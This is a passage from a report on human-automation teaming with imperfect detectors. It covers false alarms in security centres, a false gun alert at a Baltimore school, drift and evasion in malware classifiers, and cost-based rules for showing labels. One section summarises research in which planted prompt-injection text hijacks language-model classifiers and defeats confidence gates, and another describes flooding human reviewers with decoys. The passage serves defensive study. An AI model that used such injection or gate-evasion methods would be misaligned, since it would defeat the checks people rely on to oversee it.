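In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid does more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70%.

This is a useful summary of those studies but a poor rule for designing a detector. Reliability is the share of all outputs that are correct, so it depends heavily on how rare the problem is. The detector in the network example classifies 99% of events correctly, far above the limit, but 99% of its alerts are false.

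The break-even point should also vary with the task, because it depends on how well people do without help. It was 63% for tentative labels on the camera-trap photos and 86% for always choosing between two labels on the tank. These figures measure different things, which is a good reason not to apply one percentage to both cases.

The crossover implies that people keep using aids they would be better off without, since a bad aid shouldn't harm someone who can ignore it. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when people were busy, and suggested that busy people depend on a poor aid to save effort for their other tasks. Participants in the chemical-plant experiment also relied on a poor aid, acting on most alerts from an alarm that was wrong more often than right.

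From studies of power stations, mills and ships, Axelsson concluded that most operators would completely lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false, though he noted that nobody had yet tested this in intrusion detection. The plant experiment suggests he was too pessimistic about compliance, at least for students in a laboratory, who don't face the same false alarms month after month.

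### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks, and interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One practitioner reported that about 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

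The 99% in the paper's title is the estimate of one analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from benign triggers, where the detector correctly found what it was looking for but the cause was legitimate. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure doesn't mean that the software was wrong 99% of the time.

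One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack that slips such commands into a website. The analysts couldn't safely turn off the rule that triggered these alarms. In another case, analysts saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team beside them, who couldn't explain it. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

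*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a significant problem. The two studies may disagree partly because people use "false positive" differently. An analyst who sees the furniture alarm as the tool working correctly won't count it as a false positive, but still has to spend five minutes checking it.

A better classifier may not remove benign triggers, because the activity looks like an attack. The system needs more information about the organization, such as which machine runs the security scans. If 600 of the 1,000 daily false alerts came from a few known sources, filtering those out would cut the workload by about 60%, though precision would rise only from 1% to 2.4%. However, an attacker who takes over the scanning machine could use the filter to avoid detection.

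Fear of missing a real attack can also increase the number of alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that companies that monitor other firms' networks pass on many doubtful alarms, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines. The customer then has to check these alarms.

#### Right decisions, wrong explanations

Security analysts can often tell that an alarm is harmless without knowing what caused it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own security operations centre in Europe. In one case, the organization's own vulnerability scanner had set off 15 alerts in four hours, and in another, an unstable wireless connection had set off the alert. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why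 in their own words. They made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the true cause.

For an operator choosing between two labels, the 39% may be the more relevant figure, since choosing a label means identifying a cause. It could also be too pessimistic, because these analysts had to come up with the cause themselves, and a list containing the right one might have helped. Neither experience nor self-confidence was a good guide to whose explanations were right, so a centre can't just send the hard cases to its most confident analysts. The study covers only one centre and six cases, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that its results apply more widely.

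When attacks are rare, analysts who are 83% accurate still pass on many false alarms. If analysts in the network example were right about 83% of the true alerts and 83% of the false alarms, they would pass on 8 real attacks and 170 false alarms a day, so fewer than 5% of the alerts they passed on would be real. The six cases can't show whether analysts are equally accurate on true alerts and false alarms.

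The same calculation applies to an AI agent that reviews alerts before a person sees them. Suppose the agent passes on 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. It then reduces the 1,010 alerts to 59, of which 9.4 are real, so precision rises to 16% and one analyst can handle the work that needed 14. But the agent also discards one real attack every two days, in addition to those the detector missed. These figures depend on the agent having information that the detector lacks. If it uses the same readings and makes the same mistakes, it will pass on many more of the false alerts.

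### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

When real attacks are rare, operators are more likely to dismiss the ones they see. This can happen even if they are trying to make as few mistakes as possible.

Imagine that each alert leaves the operator with an impression of how suspicious it is. For false alerts, the impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0. For real attacks, they follow an identical curve centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap and the operator has to choose a cut-off. To make the fewest mistakes overall, the operator should set it at

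1 + ½ ln(false alerts per real attack)

| Share of alerts that are real | Best cut-off | Real attacks dismissed | False alerts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The operator is equally good at telling attacks from false alerts in all three rows. The only difference is how much evidence it takes to overcome the odds. An operator who dismisses 90% of real attacks isn't doing the job, but that figure results from treating a missed attack and a needless response as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off in the last row goes back to 1.0.

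In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) asked people to compare pairs of photos, taken about a year and a half apart on average, and spot the pairs that showed two different people. People missed a larger share of these mismatches when they made up 10% of the pairs than when they made up 50%. This remained true in further experiments that let people correct their first answer, made them state how certain they were, or offered a second look. Haste alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the misses, and an "Are you sure?" button might not prevent many of them.

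In the passport experiment described earlier, half of the lists contained a match. Real fraud is much rarer, so officers at work might miss a larger share of the matches than they did in the test.

One remedy is to mix in test alerts. If a centre added 100 realistic staged attacks to the 1,010 daily alerts, about 10% of the alerts would look like real attacks instead of 1%. Analysts would also get quick feedback on the staged attacks they missed. At five minutes each, the test alerts would take more than eight hours of staff time a day, so a centre with a growing backlog would have to reduce its false alarms first.

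### From a false gun alert to armed police

On the evening of October 20, 2025, armed police stopped and searched students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software misclassified something in a student's hand as a gun. Taki Allen, who was 16, told The Baltimore Banner that he had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice and had put the empty bag in his pocket. Officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but he said they found only the bag.

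The software came from Omnilert, the same company as in Nashville, and searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's safety staff must validate or cancel each alert, and that police should respond only to validated ones. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for information. The timeline combines the district's account with the company's.

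| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an image. Omnilert's own reviewers think it looks like a gun and forward it. |
| 7:04 | School and police staff receive the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
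| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Omnilert's reviewers were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they could judge only from the same images. A company spokesperson told the Banner that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the student held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so. Allen, who saw the image, disagreed. The state's inspector general for education later attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as to the bag.

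Three people then reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it within two minutes, but the principal reported not noticing the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds. The principal had opened the link in the original text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that 15 people received the alert, and that zooming in on the image on a phone could make someone overlook the text message cancelling it.

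The doubt about the label was also lost as the alert was passed on. At 7:04 staff had a possible gun to review, but by 7:23 police were responding to a person with a weapon. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the students' allegation that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would mean the officer received the picture without the cancellation.

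The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. That figure would have meant little without the system's record on similar alerts. Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students describe more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some of these alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were more like the benign triggers that security analysts describe.

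The principal took the alert seriously, so this wasn't alarm fatigue. Thousands of alerts over two years across 165 schools may mean only one or two a month for each principal, which is too few to make most people stop responding. It is also reasonable to take a possible gun seriously even when the odds are 100 to 1 against it. But at those odds the sensible response is to have somebody look again, and three people had already done that.

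Sending the alert to fewer people, rather than adding another reviewer, might have prevented the police response. In Charles County, Maryland, which uses the same product, alerts go only to the security team, whose director told the Banner that "principals are not security experts". The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and have them use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

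The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page, they want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems without adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. One inexpensive change would be to show the cancellation on the alert itself, so that anyone opening the link after 7:06 would have seen "cancelled: no weapon" across the picture. A screenshot taken before then wouldn't show the cancellation, but the principal didn't contact the school's officer until 7:17.

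## When inputs change or an attacker interferes

A designer sets a gate's threshold using past cases, so the expected error rate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. But pumps wear out, new faults appear and attackers change tactics. Some attackers also target the gate itself, or the people who review the cases it withholds.

### How a gate goes out of date

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, describe three kinds of change. In terms of the tank detector, they are:

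- **Different readings.** A worn pump fills the tank more slowly, so even normal operation looks unfamiliar.
- **Different class frequencies.** Spoofing becomes more common, though each spoofing attack looks the same as before.
- **Different meanings.** Readings that used to come only from a failed sensor now also come from a new kind of attack.

Security researchers often call all three "concept drift", because in practice it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a detector's errors.

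A change in class frequencies can make a well-calibrated probability wrong. Suppose the detector gives an event a 0.90 probability of being a failed sensor and 0.10 of being spoofing, and that these figures were right last year. If spoofing is now ten times as common and sensor failures are as common as before, the odds of a failed sensor fall from 9:1 to 9:10. The screen still shows 0.90 for such events, but the label is now right only about 47% of the time.

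A new class causes a different problem because the classifier can only assign events to the classes it was trained on. The usual formula for turning raw scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between the scores, so an event that fits every class badly can get the same probabilities as one that fits a single class well. The table shows this for the three-class detector, with a gate that adds a second label when the top probability is below 0.75.

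| Event | Raw scores (failed sensor / spoofing / normal) | Class probabilities | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failed sensor | 6.0 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 0.94 / 0.05 / 0.01 | Failed sensor |
| New attack, clear readings | 1.0 / −2.0 / −3.6 | 0.94 / 0.05 / 0.01 | Failed sensor |
| New attack, mixed readings | 0.6 / 0.28 / −1.8 | 0.55 / 0.40 / 0.05 | Failed sensor; spoofing attack |

The new attack with clear readings gives the operator one confident wrong label, and the one with mixed readings gives two wrong labels. A gate that withholds uncertain labels would help with the mixed readings, but no threshold would help with the clear ones, because their probabilities are identical to those of an ordinary failed sensor. A conformal list doesn't help either, because it can't include a class that the model has never seen. Its containment rate for a new attack is therefore zero, whatever the target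 rate.

### Comparing a new case with past ones

The raw scores in the table do distinguish the new attack from the ordinary fault. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, used this kind of information to detect when a malware classifier was going out of date. (Malware is malicious software.) Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and checks each of its decisions:

1. Score how badly the new sample fits its predicted class. If the classifier draws a boundary between malicious and harmless apps, for example, a sample near the boundary fits badly.
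2. Find the share of past members of that class that fit as badly or worse. This share is the sample's p-value.
3. Compare the p-value with a threshold for that class, chosen beforehand to separate right decisions from wrong ones in labelled data.
4. Accept the label if the p-value reaches the threshold. Otherwise, set the sample aside.

If 300 of 1,000 past failed sensors fit their class at least as badly as the new event does, the event's p-value is 0.30 and it looks ordinary. If only four do, its p-value is 0.004 and the label is suspect. Unlike class probabilities, p-values don't have to add up to 1, so a new attack can get a low p-value for every known class.

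Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, describes a test of this on Windows malware. The classifier trained on several malware families but not on one called Tracur, and then classified Tracur samples. The samples' p-values were all close to zero, but some of their class probabilities were above 0.5, even though every family the classifier could output was wrong.

#### Results over four years

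Barbero and colleagues found two problems with the original work. Its Android test combined two app collections that differed more than apps normally do from one year to the next, so the drift was unusually easy to detect. The method also retrained the classifier once for every training sample, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

Their successor, Transcendent, includes faster versions. One, which took 11.5 hours, calculates p-values from a single held-out part of the training data. Another divides the data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers, each on all but one part, and accepts a label if most of the ten checks accept it.

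A classifier trained on Android apps from 2014 was tested month by month on apps from the next four years. Without a gate, it became worse than random guessing within a year. With the gate that used the single held-out part, the F1 score of the accepted labels, which reflects both false alerts and missed malware, stayed above 0.8 for two years. The table gives averages over all four years.

| Which labels the system accepts | F1, one held-out part | F1, ten parts and a vote |
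|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41–0.44 | 0.46–0.48 |
| Those with a high enough class probability | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Those with a high enough p-value | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Accepting only labels with high class probability was nearly useless on the Android apps, though it worked much better on a collection of PDF files whose features changed little over time. An earlier method that used conformal prediction to reject uncertain cases also failed on the apps. The labels it accepted were about as good as those it rejected, probably because conformal guarantees require new cases to resemble the held-out ones.

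For the version with one held-out part, the rejected labels had an F1 of zero, which shows that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues take this to mean that every rejected label was wrong, but F1 ignores harmless apps correctly labelled harmless, so some of the rejections may have been unnecessary.

A p-value check also can't detect an attack whose measured features look normal. If new malware has the same permissions and components as a harmless app, it will fit the harmless class well.

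### Limited review and deliberate evasion

Transcendent set aside about 26 apps a day from a test collection that averaged about 140 a day, which is manageable for a company that can review 80. But *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection under drift, cites an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store. Barbero and colleagues allowed a rejection rate of up to 15% when setting their thresholds. At that rate, 10,000 apps would produce 1,500 reviews a day, almost 19 times what the company could handle.

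Such a gate must also keep working as malware changes. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) separately tests whether wrong labels get lower confidence than right ones and whether this ranking and the gate's rejections stay consistent over time. A single accuracy figure for the accepted labels could hide a failure of either.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested Transcendent and another drift detector, CADE, against deliberate evasion. In most experiments, reviewers could inspect only the 500 most unusual of a month's 4,103 or 6,212 samples. To succeed, malware had to be labeled harmless by the classifier and stay out of those 500.

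CADE measures how far a sample is from the centre of each known class. It could detect strong attempts to fool the classifier because the altered malware no longer resembled anything in the training data. The version of Transcendent in this test instead measured distance from the boundary between classes, so a sample far on the harmless side counted as a good fit even if it was also far from every known harmless program. This gives designers a reason to measure distance from past cases directly. For example, the tank's nearest-neighbour classifier could report "unknown" when even the closest training cases are far away.

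### Confidence gates under attack

An attacker who controls part of a model's input may be able to change the label the model gives. With language models, the attacker can do this by prompt injection, which means planting text in a document that the model will read. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confidence gate would catch the changed labels.

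Yao and colleagues had five systems sort news articles into four topics. Three were general language models. The other two, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, were decision models, which only choose among given options. In the larger of two tests, the researchers used 500 clean articles, with no planted text, to set each system's threshold so that about 5% of clean articles would raise an alarm and go to a person. They then tried planted texts on 400 other articles. A basic text promoted a wrong topic, and a stronger one was also designed to make the model more confident in that topic.

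| System | False alarms on clean articles | Labels changed by basic text | Changed labels caught | Labels changed by stronger text | Changed labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 5.5% | 65% | 64% | 100% | 5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 4.8% | 31% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 5.2% | 30% | 47% | 100% | 1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 4.5% | 1% | 0 of 2 | 75% | 23% |
| Jev 1.14 | 4.2% | 10% | 33% | 16% | 41% |

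At least on the language models, the gate caught about half of the changed labels when the attacker ignored it and almost none when the attacker planned for it. Jev 1.14 did better mainly because the planted text rarely changed the label it gave.

#### Why good ranking isn't enough

The confidence scores look much better when judged only by how well they rank answers. On the language models with the basic text, an answer changed by the attack had a lower confidence score than a clean one about 90% of the time. A designer who saw only that figure might reasonably expect the gate to work.

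A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 90 of 100 clean articles get a confidence of 0.99, the other ten get between 0.60 and 0.70, and every changed label gets 0.80. A changed label then has lower confidence than a clean one 90% of the time. But a gate that may stop only five clean articles must have its threshold below 0.70, so it catches no changed labels. To catch them, the threshold would have to be above 0.80, which would stop ten clean articles instead of five.

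The real systems had the same problem, because most clean answers were nearly certain. In the smaller test, the language models' thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72, so an answer just above the threshold could pass even though it was less confident than almost every clean answer. In the larger test, allowing false alarms on 10% of clean articles raised the share of changed labels caught to 65–78% for the basic text, but to at most 14% for the stronger text.

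The choice of clean articles also strongly affected how many changed labels the gate missed. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly set the threshold for gpt-6-luna from random samples of 100 clean articles, the gate usually missed 24% to 64% of the changed labels. A designer who tests a gate with one small sample could easily misjudge how well it works.

Any detector, not just one for text, can have this gap between ranking and blocking if nearly all of its ordinary cases score close to 1, because the few that don't will account for all the false alarms allowed.

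#### Second opinions and separated inputs

Checking the label with another of the language models didn't help against the stronger text, because the second model chose the same wrong topic in 99–100% of cases. Checking with Jev 1.14 worked much better on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, where only about one in nine of the changed labels passed the combined check. But with gpt-6-luna, the two systems disagreed on 6% of clean articles, which already exceeded the allowance for false alarms.

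The most effective defence for the language models was to separate the article from the instructions. Yao and colleagues marked the article as data and put the rules for handling it in a separate developer message. The stronger planted text then changed only 1–3% of labels, and accuracy on clean articles barely changed. This defence acts on the input and doesn't rely on confidence to detect bad answers. They tested it only on news articles and with a few planted texts, so it may do less well against more determined attackers.

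### Flooding the reviewers

An attack can also do harm without changing any labels. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that even failed attacks can push many confident decisions into human review. An attacker could use this, or a flood of decoy alerts, to keep reviewers too busy to notice a real attack.

In the simplest version of Huang and Zhu's attention model, alerts arrive at random, and the operator drops the current alert whenever the system highlights a new one. A correct decision requires a minimum amount of uninterrupted time, so the system highlights only every second or third alert, or fewer, and the rest go unchecked.

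The table shows a case in which two alerts arrive, on average, in the time it takes to judge one. It uses Huang and Zhu's assumptions that 60% of alerts are decoys and that an operator with enough time recognizes every decoy and 90% of real attacks.

| Alerts highlighted | Chance of enough time for a highlighted alert | Correct decisions per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 13 |
| Every second | 41% | 19 |
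| Every third | 68% | 22 |
| Every fourth | 86% | 21 |
| Every fifth | 95% | 18 |

Highlighting every third alert gives the most correct decisions, although the operator never looks at the other two thirds. Huang and Zhu's own simulations show a similar pattern for overall risk when a missed inspection does about as much harm as a correct decision does good. If missed inspections are much more harmful, the best strategy in the model is to look at as many alerts as possible, however briefly. The model also predicts more wrong or undecided inspections as alerts arrive faster or take longer to judge.

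These predictions come from calculations, not tests with operators, and some of the assumptions are doubtful. Real operators can finish checking one alert before turning to the next. More time may not always improve accuracy, since late guesses in Heyer and colleagues' face searches were error-prone.

Choosing every third alert regardless of its content is also crude. A system that ranks alerts even moderately well should do better, unless the attacker can influence the ranking. The model is more useful as an argument against making every alert flash and beep.

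### Defences and their costs

#### Watching the answer rate

The easiest defence is to track the share of cases in which the system names a class, because this requires no labelled data. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rise in rejections as a sign that the model is going out of date. If a detector normally names a class for 80% of 1,000 independent events a day, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall to 75% would be worth investigating.

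Somebody has to investigate each fall in the answer rate, and the cause may be a harmless change such as a new pump. More seriously, the rate does not fall when the model is confidently wrong. The new attack with clear readings in the first table, for example, would count as an answered case. Tracking the rate for each class could reveal a sudden increase in "failed sensor" labels, but only if the attack is frequent enough to stand out.

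#### An explicit "unknown" label

"Unknown" should mean that the event doesn't fit any known class, and the screen should distinguish it from uncertainty between two known causes. An operator who reads "failed sensor or spoofing" will look for evidence to choose between them, while "unlike any recorded event" gives the operator a reason to look for other causes.

Most of these warnings will be false if new attacks are rare. With a p-value threshold of 0.01, about 1% of familiar events would trigger a warning. At 1,000 events a day, that is about 300 false warnings a month, perhaps with only one new attack in that time. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false warnings to check but makes it easier to miss the new attack.

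#### Recalibration and retraining

If only the class frequencies have changed, a designer can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. The designer multiplies each probability by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, 0.90 × 1 and 0.10 × 10 become 0.47 and 0.53 after rescaling, so "spoofing" is now the more likely label. The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the designer estimates the new frequencies.

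A new class requires retraining with correct labels. DroidEvolver, another malware detector that Barbero and colleagues tested, updated itself using its own predicted labels. This kept it fairly stable for most of a two-year test, but its performance fell sharply in the last four months as its mistakes fed back into its training. Having people check the labels breaks this loop but takes time. An attacker could still sabotage the classifier by planting correctly labelled samples in the new training data, an attack that Yang and colleagues studied.

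#### Limits per source

Limiting how many reviews one source can trigger keeps that source from filling the whole queue. Suppose a team can review 80 alerts a day and one device produces 1,000. With a daily limit of five reviews per device, the team can still review 75 alerts from other devices.

The limit protects the other sources but doesn't help the team find a real attack hidden in the flood. If one of the 1,000 alerts is real and the team picks five at random, it has a 0.5% chance of seeing it. Someone should therefore treat the flood itself as one urgent incident. An attacker who controls many devices can also keep each one under the limit, and a strict limit may delay alerts from a legitimate source that produces unusually many of them.

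#### Random audits of confident cases

A gate sends people only the cases it is unsure about, so confident mistakes can continue unnoticed. The remedy is to have people check some of the confident cases too, chosen at random so that an attacker can't predict which ones. If a share *e* of confident labels is wrong, an audit of *n* cases finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

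Audits are good for noticing a general decline in accuracy but poor at catching a rare attack. If 2% of labels are wrong, auditing 50 cases has a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and auditing 150 has a 95% chance. At five minutes each, 150 audits take 12.5 hours. If the errors come from a new attack that accounts for one confident case in 10,000, those 150 audits have only a 1.5% chance of finding it.

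A designer can improve those odds by auditing more of the labels that would do the most harm if wrong, such as "normal operation" on a critical machine. As with face matches, the auditors should judge each case before they see its label. Their findings can also help with recalibration. Reviewing withheld cases can't replace these audits, because it doesn't measure how often the confident labels are right.

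## Choosing a policy from costs, staffing and field results

The system can choose which report to show for each event if the costs of a wrong answer, a second label and a withheld label are measured on the same scale. It can then compare the three reports and show the one with the lowest cost.

### A rule for one label, two or none

Let a wrong final answer cost 1. The top two class probabilities are *p*1 and *p*2, and *d* is the chance that the operator picks the true label when it is one of the two on the screen. Reading and checking a second label costs *c*. Withholding the label costs *r*, which covers both the operator's extra time and the mistakes they make without help. If the operator simply accepts a single label, the expected costs are:

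- one label: 1 − *p*1
- two labels: *c* + 1 − *d*(*p*1 + *p*2)
- no label: *r*

The second formula has that form because a two-label report leads to the right answer only if the true label is on the list and the operator then picks it. The table uses invented values (*d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.3), so it illustrates the method and isn't a recommendation.

| Top two probabilities | One label | Two labels | No label | Cheapest report |
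|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03 | **0.05** | 0.168 | 0.30 | One label |
| 0.55, 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.195** | 0.30 | Two labels |
| 0.40, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 | **0.30** | No label |

Without the two-label option, this is Chow's rule with a threshold of 1 − *r* = 0.7. Two labels beat no label when *p*1 + *p*2 is above (1 + *c* − *r*) / *d*, here 0.83. They can't beat one label once *p*1 reaches *d* − *c*, here 0.85, because any net gain in right answers is then at most the cost of reading the second label.

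A gate on the top probability alone can't reproduce this rule. Events A and B in the section on gates both had a top probability of 0.60, but their second probabilities were 0.38 and 0.20. With the same costs, the rule shows two labels for A (an expected cost of 0.168, against 0.30 for no label) and no label for B (0.33 against 0.30).

On the water tank, the rule gives nearly the same result as the 0.85 gate. The first label was right in at least 93% of unanimous votes, so the rule reports one label for those. In split votes, the first label was right 53% to 64% of the time, and the two-label list contained the right label 89% to 100% of the time. For these split votes, reporting two labels has a cost of 0.15 to 0.25, lower than that of either alternative.

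### When *d* isn't constant

The weakest assumption is that the operator picks equally well from every list. When the list includes the true label, an operator who always takes the first label is right in *p*1 / (*p*1 + *p*2) of cases. That is 97% for the first event in the table and 58% for the second. A constant 0.9 is therefore too low for clear events and much too high for ambiguous ones, unless the operator has other evidence about the ambiguous events.

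Lowering *d* changes nothing for the first event but matters for the second, where two labels are better than no label only if *d* is above 0.75 / 0.95 = 79%. People naming emotions from a short list reached at most 64%. With *r* at 0.3, an operator that unreliable should never see two labels, even if the list always contained the correct one.

That conclusion is premature because *r* depends on the same operator's skill. Someone who can't tell a failed sensor from an attack when the screen names both will probably struggle when it names neither. Suppose *d* is 0.7 and the operator working alone is right 55% of the time, so that *r* is at least 0.45. For the second event, the cost is now 0.385 with two labels, 0.45 with one label, and 0.45 plus the operator's time with no label, so two labels are again the best choice. A designer who measures *d* but guesses *r* could easily choose the wrong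 report.

The value of *d* also depends on which labels are listed, because some of the pairs confused on the tank are much easier to tell apart by inspection than others.

### Busy shifts

Staffing affects both *c* and *r*. Suppose a wrong answer does as much damage as losing 20 minutes of staff time, a second label takes one minute, and finding the cause unaided takes six. If the operator makes no mistakes unaided, *c* is 1/20, or 0.05, and *r* is 6/20, or 0.3, as above. When the queue is long, each of those minutes also delays the alerts behind it. If that makes each minute twice as harmful but the damage from a wrong answer stays the same, *c* becomes 0.1 and *r* becomes 0.6.

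The report then changes for two kinds of event. An event at 0.40 and 0.20, which got no label on a quiet shift, now gets two (0.56 against 0.60 for the other reports). An event at 0.78 and 0.17 goes from two labels to one, because showing the second label is now worse than the errors it prevents. So a short-staffed team should withhold fewer labels and show fewer second labels on fairly clear events. Hurried operators may also choose less accurately, which would be another reason to omit the second label.

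This assumes that somebody will look at the event in any case. It doesn't cover whether to raise the alarm, which may matter more on a busy shift than what the alarm displays.

### When one mistake is much worse than another

So far this report has treated all wrong answers as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (Sonntag, Nunnari and Profitlich, 2020) describes a system that sorts photos of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. One example is a lesion with a probability of 0.67 for benign keratosis, a harmless growth, and 0.28 for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. A one-label screen would show "benign keratosis" and leave out melanoma.

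If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as examining a patient with a harmless lesion, the patient should be examined whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%, even if the model's first label is benign. For example, when the model gives benign a probability of 0.72 and melanoma 0.28, acting on the first label has an expected loss of 0.28 × 20 = 5.6, while examining the patient has an expected loss of 0.72 × 1 = 0.72.

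Sonntag and colleagues show both labels for this lesion, but their rule doesn't take harm into account. It lists every diagnosis whose probability is above 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 12.5% for eight classes. A melanoma at 10% would therefore not be listed, although by the calculation above it deserves a check. The model also labelled only 63% of the melanomas in the test as melanoma, which is another reason for a lower cut-off.

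Their display also rescales each probability so that 12.5% becomes zero and 100% stays at 100%. The 28% chance of melanoma therefore appears as a "confidence" of about 18%. A doctor who read that number as the chance of cancer would think the risk was lower than the model's estimate.

A separate cut-off for each class solves the hidden-label problem but leads to more examinations. If 1,000 lesions each have a well-calibrated 5% chance of melanoma, listing melanoma for all of them means about 950 needless examinations to find 50 cancers. That may be the right choice when missing a melanoma is judged 20 times as bad as a needless examination, but only if the clinic has room for the patients and the doctors keep taking the warning seriously. In the chemical-plant experiment, where 29% of the warnings were true, the students acted on less than a quarter of them.

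#### Two causes, one response

A broader label is better than a list when both diagnoses call for the same next step. Suppose a lesion has a 0.40 chance of being melanoma and a 0.35 chance of being squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. Either would justify an urgent referral. With the costs from the first table, the expected cost is 0.60 for one label, 0.375 for two and 0.30 for none. The label "Suspected skin cancer: refer urgently" has an expected cost of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, because the doctor doesn't have to choose between the two diagnoses.

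The specialist who sees the patient still needs the names of both causes, since the treatments differ. A system can show the broad label on the first screen and the two causes underneath.

### Fitting the rule to a particular operator

The calculations above treat the operator's skill as one or two numbers. Learning to defer replaces those numbers with a model of where this operator is strong and weak. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) train a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to a person. The training loss counts the system's error on cases it keeps and the person's error on cases it passes on. The system therefore learns to pass on cases where the person does better, which aren't always the cases that are hardest for the classifier.

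Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the classifier an extra class, "defer", which hands the case to a person. In training, "defer" counts as a good answer for each case that the person got right. If asking the person costs nothing, the best rule is to defer when the person's chance of being right on that case is higher than the top class probability. They proved that their training method leads to this rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

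An example shows what the gate alone doesn't account for. A detector is right 70% of the time on 100 doubtful sensor events and 100 doubtful network events. Its operator, an electrician, gets 90% of the sensor events and 50% of the network events right.

| Policy | Right on sensor events | Right on network events | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System labels everything | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Gate at 0.75 defers everything | 90 | 50 | 140 |
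| Learned rule defers only sensor events | 90 | 70 | 160 |

The gate does no better than having no operator, because it responds only to the system's uncertainty. On a night when a network analyst is on duty, the opposite rule would be best.

The main obstacle is that both methods need a record of each person's unaided answers on cases where the truth is known. Measuring an operator's accuracy on one kind of event to within about ten percentage points takes up to 100 answers, so covering all 15 tank scenarios could take 1,500 per operator. Pooling a whole team's answers requires fewer from each operator but loses some of the benefit, and any staff change makes the record less reliable. Madras and colleagues tested their method mainly with simulated decision makers, which don't get tired or change their behaviour when told that the system has passed them a case. The Serengeti photo experiment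 suggests that real people do behave differently when told this.

A rule that defers every case the person would handle better can also send more cases than the person has time for. If the electrician can take only 60 of the 100 sensor events, the system should send the 60 with the largest expected gain and label the rest itself.

### Breast screening: results from routine use

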